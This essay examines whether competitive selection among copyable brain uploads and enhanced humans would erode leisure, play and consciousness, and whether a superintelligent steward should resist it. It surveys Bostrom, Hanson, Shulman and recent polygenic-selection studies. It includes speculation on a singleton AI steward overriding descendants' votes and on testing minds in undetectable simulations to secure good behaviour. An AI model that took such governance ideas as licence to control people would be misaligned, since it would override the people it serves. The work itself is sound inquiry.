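# Competitive selection among uploads and enhanced humans, and whether a steward should resist it

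## Uploads, enhanced humans and the steward's problem

Competitive selection among future minds would occur if people could copy themselves, or redesign themselves or their children, and the kinds that multiplied fastest gradually became most of the population. Much of what people now value takes time and resources, including leisure, play, friendship and perhaps conscious experience itself. Competitors that did without these things could use the time and resources to multiply, so these things might dwindle even though nobody chose to give them up.

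This is a problem for anyone who hopes a steward will look after the long-term future. A steward here is a powerful agent, usually a superintelligent AI, tasked with serving humanity's descendants according to their wishes. It is an open question whether a steward could and should resist this kind of selection, and what would give it the right to do so.

### Uploads and enhanced humans

An upload is a mind that runs on a computer from a detailed model of a particular human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes the procedure. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and have software reconstruct a map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A computer would then run the map, using models of how each small component behaves. Nobody would need to understand how thought arises from the components.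 The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the work to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, given a good grasp of the language. (His later word for such a mind is "em", short for emulation.)

An upload differs from a language model that imitates someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory trace itself or report that it had none.

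Nobody is close to doing this with a human being. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded a whole brain in any organism at the level of single neurons and single spikes. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons, but wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". The company Eon Systems announced an "uploaded" fruit fly in March 2026, but its engineers designed the link between the fly's motor neurons and its simulated body instead of measuring it, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

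Uploads matter for selection mainly because of copying. If technicians can copy one upload's state to new hardware while the original keeps running, the result is two minds that start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no upbringing or training and, as Hanson points out, can start work immediately in any profession the original knows.

An enhanced human is a biological person whose abilities or dispositions have been improved through embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or implants. Embryo selection, and gene editing that reaches eggs, sperm or early embryos, change what children inherit. Drugs do not, but a family or country that keeps supplying them passes on the practice, and that can be enough for selection to act on. Selection would follow the same logic among enhanced humans as among uploads, but far more slowly, because children take years to grow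 up.

### Selection, and why fitness is not merit

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that happens because some heritable types leave more copies or offspring than others. It requires variation (members differ), inheritance (copies or offspring tend to resemble their source) and unequal multiplication (some types leave more copies or offspring). When all three conditions hold, the population's make-up changes whether or not anybody wants it to. Uploads would meet the inheritance condition almost perfectly, since a copy starts out with every trait of the original, including its attitude towards making copies.

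The process needs little else. Suppose there are a thousand uploads, one of whom likes making copies of itself while the other 999 are content as they are. Suppose also that there is enough hardware for everyone, and that the one and all its copies each make one new copy a year. After ten years that line has 1,024 members, just over half of the population. After twenty it has more than a million, about 99.9 per cent. The other 999 are all still there, and their preferences have not changed.

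In general, if a type has share p of the population and multiplies by a factor *a* in each round, while everyone else multiplies by *b*, its share after one round is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

The share rises whenever *a* is larger than *b*, however small the gap. A small gap only takes longer.

The factors *a* and *b* are the fitness of the two types, meaning the rate at which each multiplies in a given environment. If a government charged heavily for each new copy, the enthusiastic copier might lose its advantage even if its traits stayed the same. The fitness function is the rule by which an environment, including its laws and taxes, turns traits into rates of multiplication. Bostrom argues that it would be misleading to describe deliberately changing this function as helping the weak, because how a society is arranged already partly determines who counts as strong.

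Being fitter does not make the winner of a competition better, or show that it deserved the resources. Bostrom gives the example of a hypothetical disease that kills all mammals. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals in the biological sense, but nobody would think this made their victory good.

The example shows that fitness and worth can diverge, but not how often they do. Selection produced humans, along with affection, curiosity and music, so what multiplies and what is worth having presumably overlap to some extent. Guive Assadi accepts this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* but adds that it would be strange to assume a perfect correlation without further argument. That seems right, and it is enough to support the worry, because if the best futures are enormously better than the merely acceptable ones, an imperfect correlation could still mean losing a great deal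 of value.

### Why present comfort is weak evidence

The obvious reply is that things have gone fairly well so far. Evolution began with simple replicators and produced creatures with language and reason, and in the last few centuries people have become richer, healthier and longer-lived. Bostrom calls it the "Panglossian view", after Voltaire's optimist, to believe that this record is good grounds for expecting biological, cultural or technological evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable. He objects separately to the older and more recent parts of the record.

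He argues that humans are now in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions do not fit our present environment. We do not come close to maximising our offspring. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people desires for sex and for the company of children, which used to produce offspring reliably enough, and no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. With contraception, couples in rich countries now often have far fewer children than they could support.

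People are comfortable largely because of that gap. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, so Thomas Malthus's forecast that population growth would consume the gains looks refuted. Bostrom attributes this to people's limited interest in having children and to the slowness of human reproduction, both of which could change. If technology and society stayed as they are now, he expects that our species would slowly evolve a direct desire for children, or an instinctive aversion to birth control, unless a culture that favoured large families spread first. Groups with very high fertility already exist. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in a 1953 study. Hanson had made the same point ten years before Bostrom. He described low fertility in Europe as "a temporary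 aberration" that followed from rapid changes in the human environment, and noted that a few centuries is only about a dozen generations.

People get their values from friends, schools and books as well as from parents, so a low-fertility culture may be able to keep recruiting the children of large families, as it plainly does now. Hanson replies that openness to other people's values may itself be heritable, through genes or upbringing. Families whose children resist recruitment would then grow at the expense of the rest. This outcome is plausible over a very long run, but the argument doesn't establish how long it would take.

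Assadi also argues that technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to stay advantageous long enough to displace its rivals, so societies can keep habits that put them at a disadvantage. His example is the many countries that restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. If technical progress ever slowed, selection would have time to take effect. He concedes that some choices, such as constitutions and the doctrines of world religions, have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

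Present comfort is therefore weak evidence about a time when people can multiply quickly and some want to, though it is not a sign of coming ruin either. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that undirected evolution leads somewhere bad, and he recommends agnosticism.

The older part of the record, from the first cells to the first philosophers, has a different defect, which is that only survivors can inspect it. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone able to wonder about its origins. All observers would then live on the remaining 0.1 per cent and look back on an unbroken ascent. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded. Because observers are certain to see this ascent on either hypothesis, it gives no support to the idea that life's prospects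 are generally good.

This objection has limits. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence treat that existence as evidence for the hypothesis on which observers are common, and on those theories the ascent still has some weight as evidence. More importantly, the filter applies only to what observers need in order to exist. They do not need antibiotics or rising wages, so survivorship cannot explain away the improvements of the last two hundred years. The case against relying on those improvements has to depend on the disequilibrium argument alone.

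### How the idea developed

Hanson's 1994 essay is an early statement of the whole mechanism. He assumed that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI, and argued that fast, cheap copying would make the Darwinian evolution of human values "a powerful force in human history" again. He expected wages to fall as copies multiplied but total wealth to rise, and concluded that nearly everyone could gain. So far, AI is well ahead of emulation. This weakens his forecast more than the mechanism, which applies to any mind that can copy itself and pass on its traits.

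Bostrom examined the same mechanism in a paper that he circulated in draft in May 2001 and that Hanson commented on, but he reached a much darker conclusion. He asked what would happen to "eudaemonic agents", which are conscious and do some things for their own sake, if they competed with agents that drop any activity that doesn't help them compete. He answered that eudaemonic agents might vanish, or survive as a shrinking fraction of a population that had taken most of the universe's resources.

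Later writers extended the idea beyond uploads. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) started from the familiar worry that a race tempts AI developers to cut corners on safety, and observed that the same pressure acts on anything else that people value even though it reduces performance. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. He calls the long-run danger "value erosion", in which competition spreads forms of life, which might be countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values.

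Assadi credits Dafoe with the term but prefers to start from a neutral one, "evolutionary future", which means a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future may be good or bad. His precedent is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territory from hunter-gatherers, who over thousands of years had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Assadi calls this reading of the archaeology only plausible, but if it is right, most of humanity ended up in a way of life that it would probably have voted against. Agriculture also made cities and writing possible, which is a good reason to keep the definition neutral.

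In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that even if machines did all the work and served their owners faithfully, some owners might still be at a competitive disadvantage because of their values. He set aside two questions that people often confuse with this one, whether human workers can keep up with machines and whether engineers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend.

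### The problem for a steward

Suppose a faithful and very capable steward is instructed to serve humanity's descendants as they wish. For a single generation, that instruction is clear enough. Over many generations, selection determines who the descendants are and therefore what they wish for, so a steward that obeys them may simply be acting on whatever wishes selection has produced.

Suppose the thousand uploads vote at the outset, 999 to one, to reserve a tenth of their hardware for games and music. Ten years later the copying line has its majority and wants to use that tenth for more copies. A steward that gives each mind one vote will hand it over, even though the original 999 still want what they voted for. The steward has followed its instructions and nobody has deceived it. In 1994 Hanson already suspected that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification among uploads.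 The problem arises only if the minds that copy themselves fastest want something different from the rest, but their wants are part of the reason they copy themselves so fast.

A steward could instead keep following the first vote forever. Assadi thinks AI systems with unchanging goals might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, and he would count that as humanity choosing its future, provided some group of humans had once picked the goals. But such a steward would be serving the ancestors of the current population. It also can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because the rules it upholds about property, loans and copying help determine which traits selection favours.

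Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could restrain selection. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or a benevolent superintelligent machine. He thinks a lesser power that gave up productivity for play would lose ground to rivals that did not. On this view, a steward able to solve the problem would have to be a singleton or act for one, which makes the question of its authority much more pressing.

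A steward could respond in three broad ways. One is to leave selection alone, on the grounds that its results may be tolerable and that control on such a scale is more dangerous than competition. Another is to forbid only the most dangerous types, such as agents with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which want growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. The third is to change what selection favours, using taxes, subsidies and laws that let conscious and playful agents compete successfully. Bostrom prefers this option if undirected evolution turns out to lead to bad outcomes.

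## How fast copying and enhancement let selection act

The faster selection acts, the less time a steward would have to respond. Among uploads, its speed depends largely on economics, because every copy needs hardware that somebody has to pay for.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson works through the economics with an imaginary upload, a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more minds like hers. Someone offers to pay for a copy, on the understanding that the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends mainly on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

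When lawyers earn far more than her minimum, the copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its hardware and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Other feelings will move her minimum up or down (she may like the company and dislike the competition for clients), but she will agree to be copied if the expected income is high enough. She will then agree to the next offer too, and so will her copies, since they think as she does. They will stop agreeing when the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to their minimum.

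Suppose legal work pays 100 a month, and three equally good uploads think life is worth living only if they earn at least 60, 40 and 25 respectively. Each allows copies of itself until the wage falls to its minimum. The first stops at 60, the second at 40 and the third at 25. By then, anyone who needs more than 25 must leave the trade or live on less than they think makes life worth living. There are far more lawyers than before, and most are copies of the third upload.

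This result doesn't depend on the average lawyer's attitude. Even if 99 lawyers in a hundred refused on principle to be copied, copies of a few willing ones could still fill the profession. Hanson's argument does require enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A single family of copies might limit its numbers. He expects some families to decide centrally how many copies to make so that they can recover the cost of their training, much as a software company charges more for a program than another copy costs to produce.

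For an upload, a subsistence wage just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run it. Few people today would work on those terms, so if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well before that point. Hanson doubts they would stay the same, because each fall in wages leaves a population with more of the people who will accept it. The outcome could be a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income is near the cost of staying alive.

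Several things would slow this down. Early uploads might have poor bodies or none, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs from colleagues, and markets take time to absorb newcomers. A million near-identical minds may also do badly in trades that need fresh ideas, though Hanson thinks a standard product could be an advantage in contract law. Only the need for fresh ideas looks like a lasting obstacle to one family filling a trade, and it would protect variety more than wages.

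### Why productivity becomes fitness

Wages buy copies. If each upload in a family earns w a month, spends m on upkeep and on itself, and puts the rest towards new copies that cost K each, the family grows at a monthly rate of

g = (w − m) / K.

Suppose an upload's upkeep is 90 a month and a copy costs 1,000. If ordinary uploads earn 1,000 a month and a more productive family earns 1,100, both groups grow very fast, and the ordinary uploads lose only population share. Once competition has cut those wages to 85 and 93.5, the productive family's advantage is still ten per cent, but only that family can cover its upkeep. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the same effect. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a new line with a modest advantage can outbid the others for the machines they run on.

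Spending on oneself lowers g, as earning less does. Hanson therefore expects selection to remove "frills" that don't add enough long-term output to cover their cost, but to keep rest that makes a worker more productive.

The formula also shows that the enthusiastic copier in the previous section was unrealistic because its hardware was free. Hanson argues that when hardware costs money, uploads who copy themselves just because they like having copies would be more numerous in the short term, but would later lose out in both wealth and numbers to uploads who copy only when it is profitable. The long-run winners would be lines that get the best return on all their investments, including copies, skills and rest. They would also be careful with risk, since returns compound and a line that stakes everything on each venture eventually loses everything.

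### Copies against resources

Because a new copy can immediately copy itself, Bostrom suggests that an upload population might double in days or less. No supply of resources could keep up for long. He points out that even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Between the tenth and twentieth years of such an expansion, the volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every 30 days would multiply by more than 10^36.

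Bostrom concludes that a welfare programme would quickly go bankrupt if it guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying. Suppose a government collects a million units of currency a month and guarantees each upload ten a month. It can support 100,000 uploads. If there are a thousand uploads at first and their number doubles every month, the money runs out in under seven months. Doubling the government's revenue every year would delay this by less than three weeks.

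A file can be duplicated almost instantly, but a mind needs a machine to run on, so, as Hanson says, the upload population could grow only as fast as factories produced new brains and bodies. Economic growth might also be much faster than today's. Shulman reports that standard models allow an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. But the growth in those models comes from the extra workers, and the models also predict falling wages. The argument against an unconditional income for every copy therefore still holds, though it wouldn't apply to a guaranteed income combined with limits on copying.

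### How long a takeover takes

The share formula from the previous section becomes simpler if we use odds, meaning a type's share divided by everyone else's share. Each round multiplies the odds by a/b. Taking natural logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

log-odds(t) = log-odds(0) + s·t.

Here s is the difference between the two types' growth rates. Suppose one type of upload starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and doubles every 30 days, while its rivals double every 33. Their growth rates are ln 2/30 and ln 2/33 per day, so s is about 0.0021 per day. The first type's log-odds start at −6.91 and reach zero when it makes up half the population, which takes 6.91/0.0021, or about 3,290 days (nine years). After another nine years, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

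For comparison, suppose a human type starts at the same odds and has ten per cent more surviving children per 30-year generation. Then s is ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per generation, and the same change takes 72 generations, or nearly 2,200 years. The uploads' advantage per round is smaller, at about 6.5 per cent, but they make the change much sooner because each round lasts 30 days instead of 30 years.

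The nine-year figure spans about 110 doublings, which would multiply the population by 10^33, so growth would hit a limit long before the end. The shares could keep changing after that, as new copies replace old ones on a fixed stock of machines, but the gap between the types may well be narrower in a crowded market. If the gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the takeover would take about 90 years.

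### Faster routes than unequal copying

The formula covers only unequal copying, but employers and investors could produce the same population sooner by choosing whom to copy. Hanson expects lenders to look for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. In the formula, this raises the starting odds but does not change s. If an employer can find the one suitable upload in a thousand and copies only her, her type makes up the whole workforce on the first day. Hanson thinks that if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

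Such a narrow start would also slow later change, since selection depends on differences between uploads. Hanson expects that once the most willing uploads had taken over, values could change only as fast as individuals drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

Self-modification could speed that up. An upload that fears losing its contract can alter itself, so a population can change without anyone being created or deleted. Hanson mentions that someone could repeatedly try the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or even torture, on the same saved mind until something worked. He doesn't recommend it but thinks somebody would do it if it were effective, and he hopes ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. Shulman is more worried, and argues that if falling behind means falling below subsistence, competition could force uploads to adopt changes that raise both their output and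 their risk of insanity or altered values.

A steward that limited only the number of copies would therefore slow unequal copying, but employers could still choose whom to copy, and workers would still face pressure to change themselves.

### Groups of copies

So far the competitors have been individuals and their families. Shulman argues that selection would favour more tightly knit groups, which he calls superorganisms. The members of a superorganism are related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

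The advantage comes mainly from members' willingness to be deleted. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could save an upload at its peak, run a copy of that state for a short task, delete it, and start a fresh copy for the next one. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could keep its members loyal by replacing each one with the same saved state before experience changed its values.

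Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that would let them agree to this. Some philosophers hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and on their view losing a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening. Hanson suggested in 1994 that selection would favour people who saw it that way. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even an upload that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another. If A makes B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably do best if B and C care equally about each other too.

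Shulman also expects competition between countries to favor such groups, since a country that banned them might fall behind one that allowed them. The difference could be stark in war. He imagines a country that destroys its enemy in a first strike but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Such losses would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but no worse than a normal day's deletions for a superorganism that could rebuild its members on new hardware.

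Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values require a lot of resources and that coordination mostly doesn't need them. Organisms, families and firms enforce loyalty on a small scale, but evolution and business achieve much less loyalty on a large scale. Copies that adapt to different tasks can't easily merge what they have learned, and resetting them all to one saved state erases that learning. Property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains with fewer resources. A copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself, as farmers have always faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. He expects some selection for uploads that accept such terms peacefully. He also expects groups somewhat larger than today's, but none the size of a civilisation.

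Hanson seems to have the better case wherever a court can enforce the contract. Shulman's examples of war and software piracy are harder to answer this way, because no court has enough authority in those cases. Both writers expect selection to favour a weaker attachment to one's own continued existence, and they disagree mainly about how far this would go.

### The breeder's equation and large families

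Children resemble their parents only partly, so the log-odds formula overstates the speed of selection on most human traits. Animal and plant breeders use a different one:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average, weighted by number of children, and the whole population's average. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If parents score two points above average on some test and heritability is 0.5, their children will on average score one point above the old average. At that rate, a gain of 15 points takes 15 generations, or about 450 years.

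Membership of a religious community can pass from parent to child much more reliably than a test score, so the log-odds formula suits it better. Bostrom cites figures from Kirk (2001) that put the reproductive fitness of Catholic women about 20 per cent above that of women of other religions. A group with that advantage would need over 1,100 years to grow from one member per 1,000 outsiders to half the population. A group with the Hutterites' nine children per woman, against two for everyone else, would get there in under five generations, or about 140 years.

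That calculation assumes that nobody leaves. If half of each generation left and took up the majority's habits, the group's share of the population would level off at about 36 per cent, short of half, because the group would supply the majority with new members faster as it grew. The size of the threat from high-fertility groups therefore depends on how many of their children stay, which makes Hanson's argument that resistance to outside values may be heritable very important. No such group makes up half of any modern country.

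### Selection measured in living people

Geneticists can now observe selection in human populations directly using polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many gene variants to predict a trait such as years of schooling. A score is entirely inherited, so its heritability is one and its expected change per generation equals its covariance with relative fitness. Relative fitness is a person's number of children divided by the average for people born at the same time.

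Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, applied this to 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People with higher genetic scores for education had slightly fewer children, which lowered the average score by the equivalent of about one week of schooling per generation. Because measured scores capture only part of the genetic influence, he estimated the full effect at about a month and a half per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more over the same period.

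Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used Iceland's genealogical records for a much larger study, *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*. They compared the scores of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 with their numbers of children. Each additional standard deviation of the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, they estimated that the average score had fallen by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation in a thousand years at a constant rate. Assuming that the unmeasured part of the genetic component behaves like the measured part, they estimated that the full component was declining by the equivalent of 0.30 IQ points per decade. Measured IQ rose ten times as fast in the middle of the twentieth century, by about 3 points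 per decade.

Most of the Icelandic effect came from the timing of births. People with high scores had their first child later, and when the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between women's scores and family size disappeared. Selection that depends on very early births could fade or reverse within a generation if such births became rare. Kong and colleagues say that a different social environment could change the effect's size and direction.

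Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, looked for such a change and didn't find one. They used 68 scores for 8,827 white Americans and counted their siblings and grandchildren as well as their children. In all three generations, scores that went with less education tended to go with larger families. They estimate that this lowers IQ by about 0.6 points per generation, but say that after so many assumptions the figure "can only be considered a guess". Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, found selection that shifts averages and also signs of weak selection against both extremes of a trait, which narrows variation and need not move the average.

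These studies show that selection is acting on living people, and that culture and schooling easily outweigh it over a few decades. Nearly all the data come from people of European descent, so the studies provide weaker evidence about other populations.

### What embryo screening adds

Embryo screening allows selection without some families outgrowing others, much as an employer can select which upload to copy. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculates polygenic scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. By 2025 companies were selling this service to couples having IVF.

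Kong and colleagues' Icelandic data allow a rough estimate of the gain from embryo selection. In those data, an education score one standard deviation higher went with 3.8 more IQ points. The scores of a couple's embryos have about 70 per cent of the population's standard deviation, so the best of ten would on average score about 1.1 population standard deviations above the couple's own average, a gain of about four IQ points. This estimate is probably too high, since few couples have ten usable embryos, and part of the link between score and IQ may come from the homes that high-scoring parents provide, which all their embryos would share. Newer scores predict better, which would raise the estimate.

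A gain of four points in one generation is about seven times the decline that Hugh-Jones and Edwards guessed for a generation of ordinary selection, but it applies only to children whose parents use the service. If one birth in a hundred involved this screening, the national average would rise by about 0.04 points per generation. That is less than the fall of roughly 0.1 points implied by the measured part of the Icelandic trend alone. For now, then, the technology has little effect on a population, and its effect would depend almost entirely on how many people used it.

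Rivalry between parents could raise that number quickly. Some traits are useful mainly when other people have less of them. A university with a thousand places admits a thousand students however able the applicants are, and if every boy grows five centimetres taller, none stands out more than before. Parents who don't care about such traits for their own sake may still select for them once their neighbours do, because otherwise their child falls behind. A higher average doesn't satisfy parents who want their child to be ahead, so the incentive is as strong in the next generation as in the first. Intelligence is only partly like this, since cleverer people also discover things that benefit others.

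### Why higher earners don't have more children

Among uploads, a higher wage buys more copies, but in rich countries the evidence mostly suggests that people with higher wages have fewer children. If they had more, enhancements that made people more productive would also raise their fertility, and higher productivity and higher fertility would spread together.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) tested 33 polygenic scores on 409,629 British people of European descent. After adjustment for differences between the volunteers and the general population, 23 of the scores were clearly related to number of children. The more strongly a score predicted high earnings in a person's first job, the more it tended to predict a small family.

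Their explanation comes from the economist Gary Becker's theory of fertility. A higher wage makes children more affordable (the income effect), but it also raises the earnings that a parent gives up by spending time on them (the substitution effect). In the simplest version, a person with wage W and N children, each taking up a fraction b of working time, has income Y = (1 − bN)W and tries to maximise u(Y) + aN, where u is the benefit of income and a is the strength of the wish for children. A small rise in the wage changes the appeal of another child by

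−b·u′(Y) − b·Y·u″(Y).

The first term, the substitution effect, is negative. The second, the income effect, is positive because each extra unit of income is worth less than the last (u″ is negative). Under Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's assumptions, the substitution effect is larger at low incomes, and the two effects nearly cancel at high ones. This fits the British results, where selection was much stronger among poorer people and people without partners. In the American data, Hugh-Jones and Edwards confirmed the pattern for income and marriage but not for education or age at first birth, so the theory has only partial support.

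In the same model, uploads are different because a copy needs no upbringing. It takes up none of its source's working time and costs only K. Income Y is then W − KN, and a higher wage changes the appeal of another copy by −K·u″(Y), which is always positive. With no childcare there is no substitution effect, so more productive uploads make more copies.

In humans, the direction of selection can depend on a mother's age and differ between the sexes. In the British data it reversed among older mothers, and for many scores it also reversed when the researchers compared women who had started their families at the same age. Icelandic women with more schooling had fewer children, but men with more schooling didn't. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that education and family size are related in opposite directions in women and men, and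 cites similar results from the Nordic countries and the United States. In a long-running Wisconsin study, by contrast, more education went with fewer children in both sexes, but the genetic disposition towards education reduced the number only in men.

If high earners don't have more children because raising them takes too much time, technology could remove that obstacle. Hanson mentioned that artificial wombs would raise the limit on human birth rates, and machines that could bring up children would matter at least as much. Rich people who wanted forty children could then pay for them, and human selection would begin to work like selection among uploads, though still with about two decades between generations. Until then, traits that raise earnings will spread mainly because parents choose them for their children, while differences in family size will favour people who start having children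 early or who want many.

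## Whether leisure and play would survive selection for work

Low wages alone would not end leisure. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and they still sang, danced and told stories. Competition among uploads could threaten these habits more, because an upload that gives them up can use the time it saves to make more copies of itself.

### The all-work scenario

Bostrom calls the extreme case "All-Work-And-No-Fun". In this scenario, the fittest way of life is ceaseless, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers are still conscious, since he treats the loss of experience as a separate danger. But the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes, love, games, art, philosophy, friendship and sport, have become rare or vanished.

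The scenario depends on four premises:

1. These activities use time and resources that a mind could spend on work or on copies.
2. Minds differ in how much they want such activities, and copies or children inherit the difference.
3. In the future economy, the activities bring in less than they cost.
4. No law, tax or agreement makes up the shortfall.

If all four are true, playful minds will make up a shrinking share of the population. When wages barely cover upkeep, an upload that spends even a tenth of its working time on play could be unable to afford any copies.

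It is hard to deny that play takes time, or that uploads would pass on their attitude to it. A steward might be able to supply the missing law or tax. Most of the disagreement is about whether the benefits of play would fail to make up for the time it takes. Bostrom doesn't claim to know. He says our taste for these activities was useful in the environment where it evolved, and asks what reason we have to be confident that it will be useful in a very different one.

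### Art and play as signals

Art and humour might survive even severe competition if future minds still needed to show one another what they were worth. Bostrom considers this possibility because evolutionary disequilibrium can't explain why people dance and joke. Our Pleistocene ancestors did many equally "useless" things, and so do other animals. The usual explanation is that such behaviour is a costly signal, a display that reveals some hidden quality because it is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens evolved to find such tails attractive. A witty poem is similarly evidence of a quick mind.

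Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. But uploads would still want to impress employers and allies.

He also expects technologically advanced minds to have more efficient ways of proving their quality. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. A future auditing firm might inspect a client's mind directly. An inspection would be as hard to fool as a display, and an honest client would need far fewer resources to pass it.

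Uploads would be particularly easy to check. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an upload economy, Hanson (2016) expects them to accept occasional tests inside simulations they can't tell from reality. Any upload in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave well. He predicts that uploads would show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know each other better. He also expects each "clan", meaning all the copies of one original human, to pay for some young members to do impressive things that many older copies can brag about. If one recital is enough to show the quality of a million copies, signalling will support only one pianist among them.

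Bostrom's last reason for doubting that signalling would preserve art is that a costly signal may have no value in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Signalling theory doesn't predict whether future minds' signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak, so it gives no reason to expect that art would survive.

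### Working life in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's forecast is less bleak than Bostrom's scenario, partly because it covers only the first period after uploading becomes cheap. He assumes competitive markets, little regulation, and minds that engineers can copy easily but alter only slightly. He expects almost all wages to fall to at most four times the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been uploaded and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks.

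Hanson expects a typical upload to run at about a thousand times human speed, so a day of its experience would take less than a minute and a half. It might work for 12 hours of that day, and would spend its free time in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. He expects uploads to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and to be married and religious more often than we are. They would value work and order more than we do, and leisure, travel and variety less.

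Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An upload would make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end or retire before the day was over. Many of the spurs' tasks would take about an hour.

He doubts that uploads would entirely lose any major human capacity, because brains are too complex to redesign. He thinks their interest in art, sex and parenting is more likely to weaken, and that the features supporting social life would last longest.

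Retirement would also preserve some leisure. Since the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, a retiree running at a thousandth of a worker's speed would cost about a thousandth as much. But the retiree would live through only one day for every thousand the worker lived through. Even if there were as many retirees as workers, the retirees' leisure would make up about 0.1 per cent of their combined experience.

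### What copying does to the need for rest

People often defend leisure by arguing that tired workers produce less. Naked Capitalism (2018) reports that factory studies from the 1930s to the 1950s found that workers produced no more in a ten-hour day than in an eight-hour one, and no more in six days than in five. This is a popular article's summary of research on one kind of labour, and the outputs were probably not exactly equal. Still, if long hours add little output, competition should favour rest even if no steward intervenes.

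Working hours in the nineteenth century suggest that pressure to work more reduces leisure more than sleep. According to GHDI's table *Daily Hours of Work (1800–1914)*, the German working day grew from 10–12 hours around 1800 to 14–16 hours between 1830 and 1860. Sleep stayed at eight hours, while leisure fell from four to six hours to two at most. The increase was smaller in American farming, where Whaples reports an estimate that hours per worker rose by 11 to 18 per cent between 1800 and 1850.

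According to Gilmore, working hours later fell from 60 to 80 a week, over a working year of about 300 days, to 40 to 48 a week with paid holidays. There are at least two possible reasons, with opposite implications for uploads. Employers may have found that shorter hours barely reduced output, in which case upload employers might find the same. Or workers may have used rising wages to buy free time, which uploads on subsistence pay could not do.

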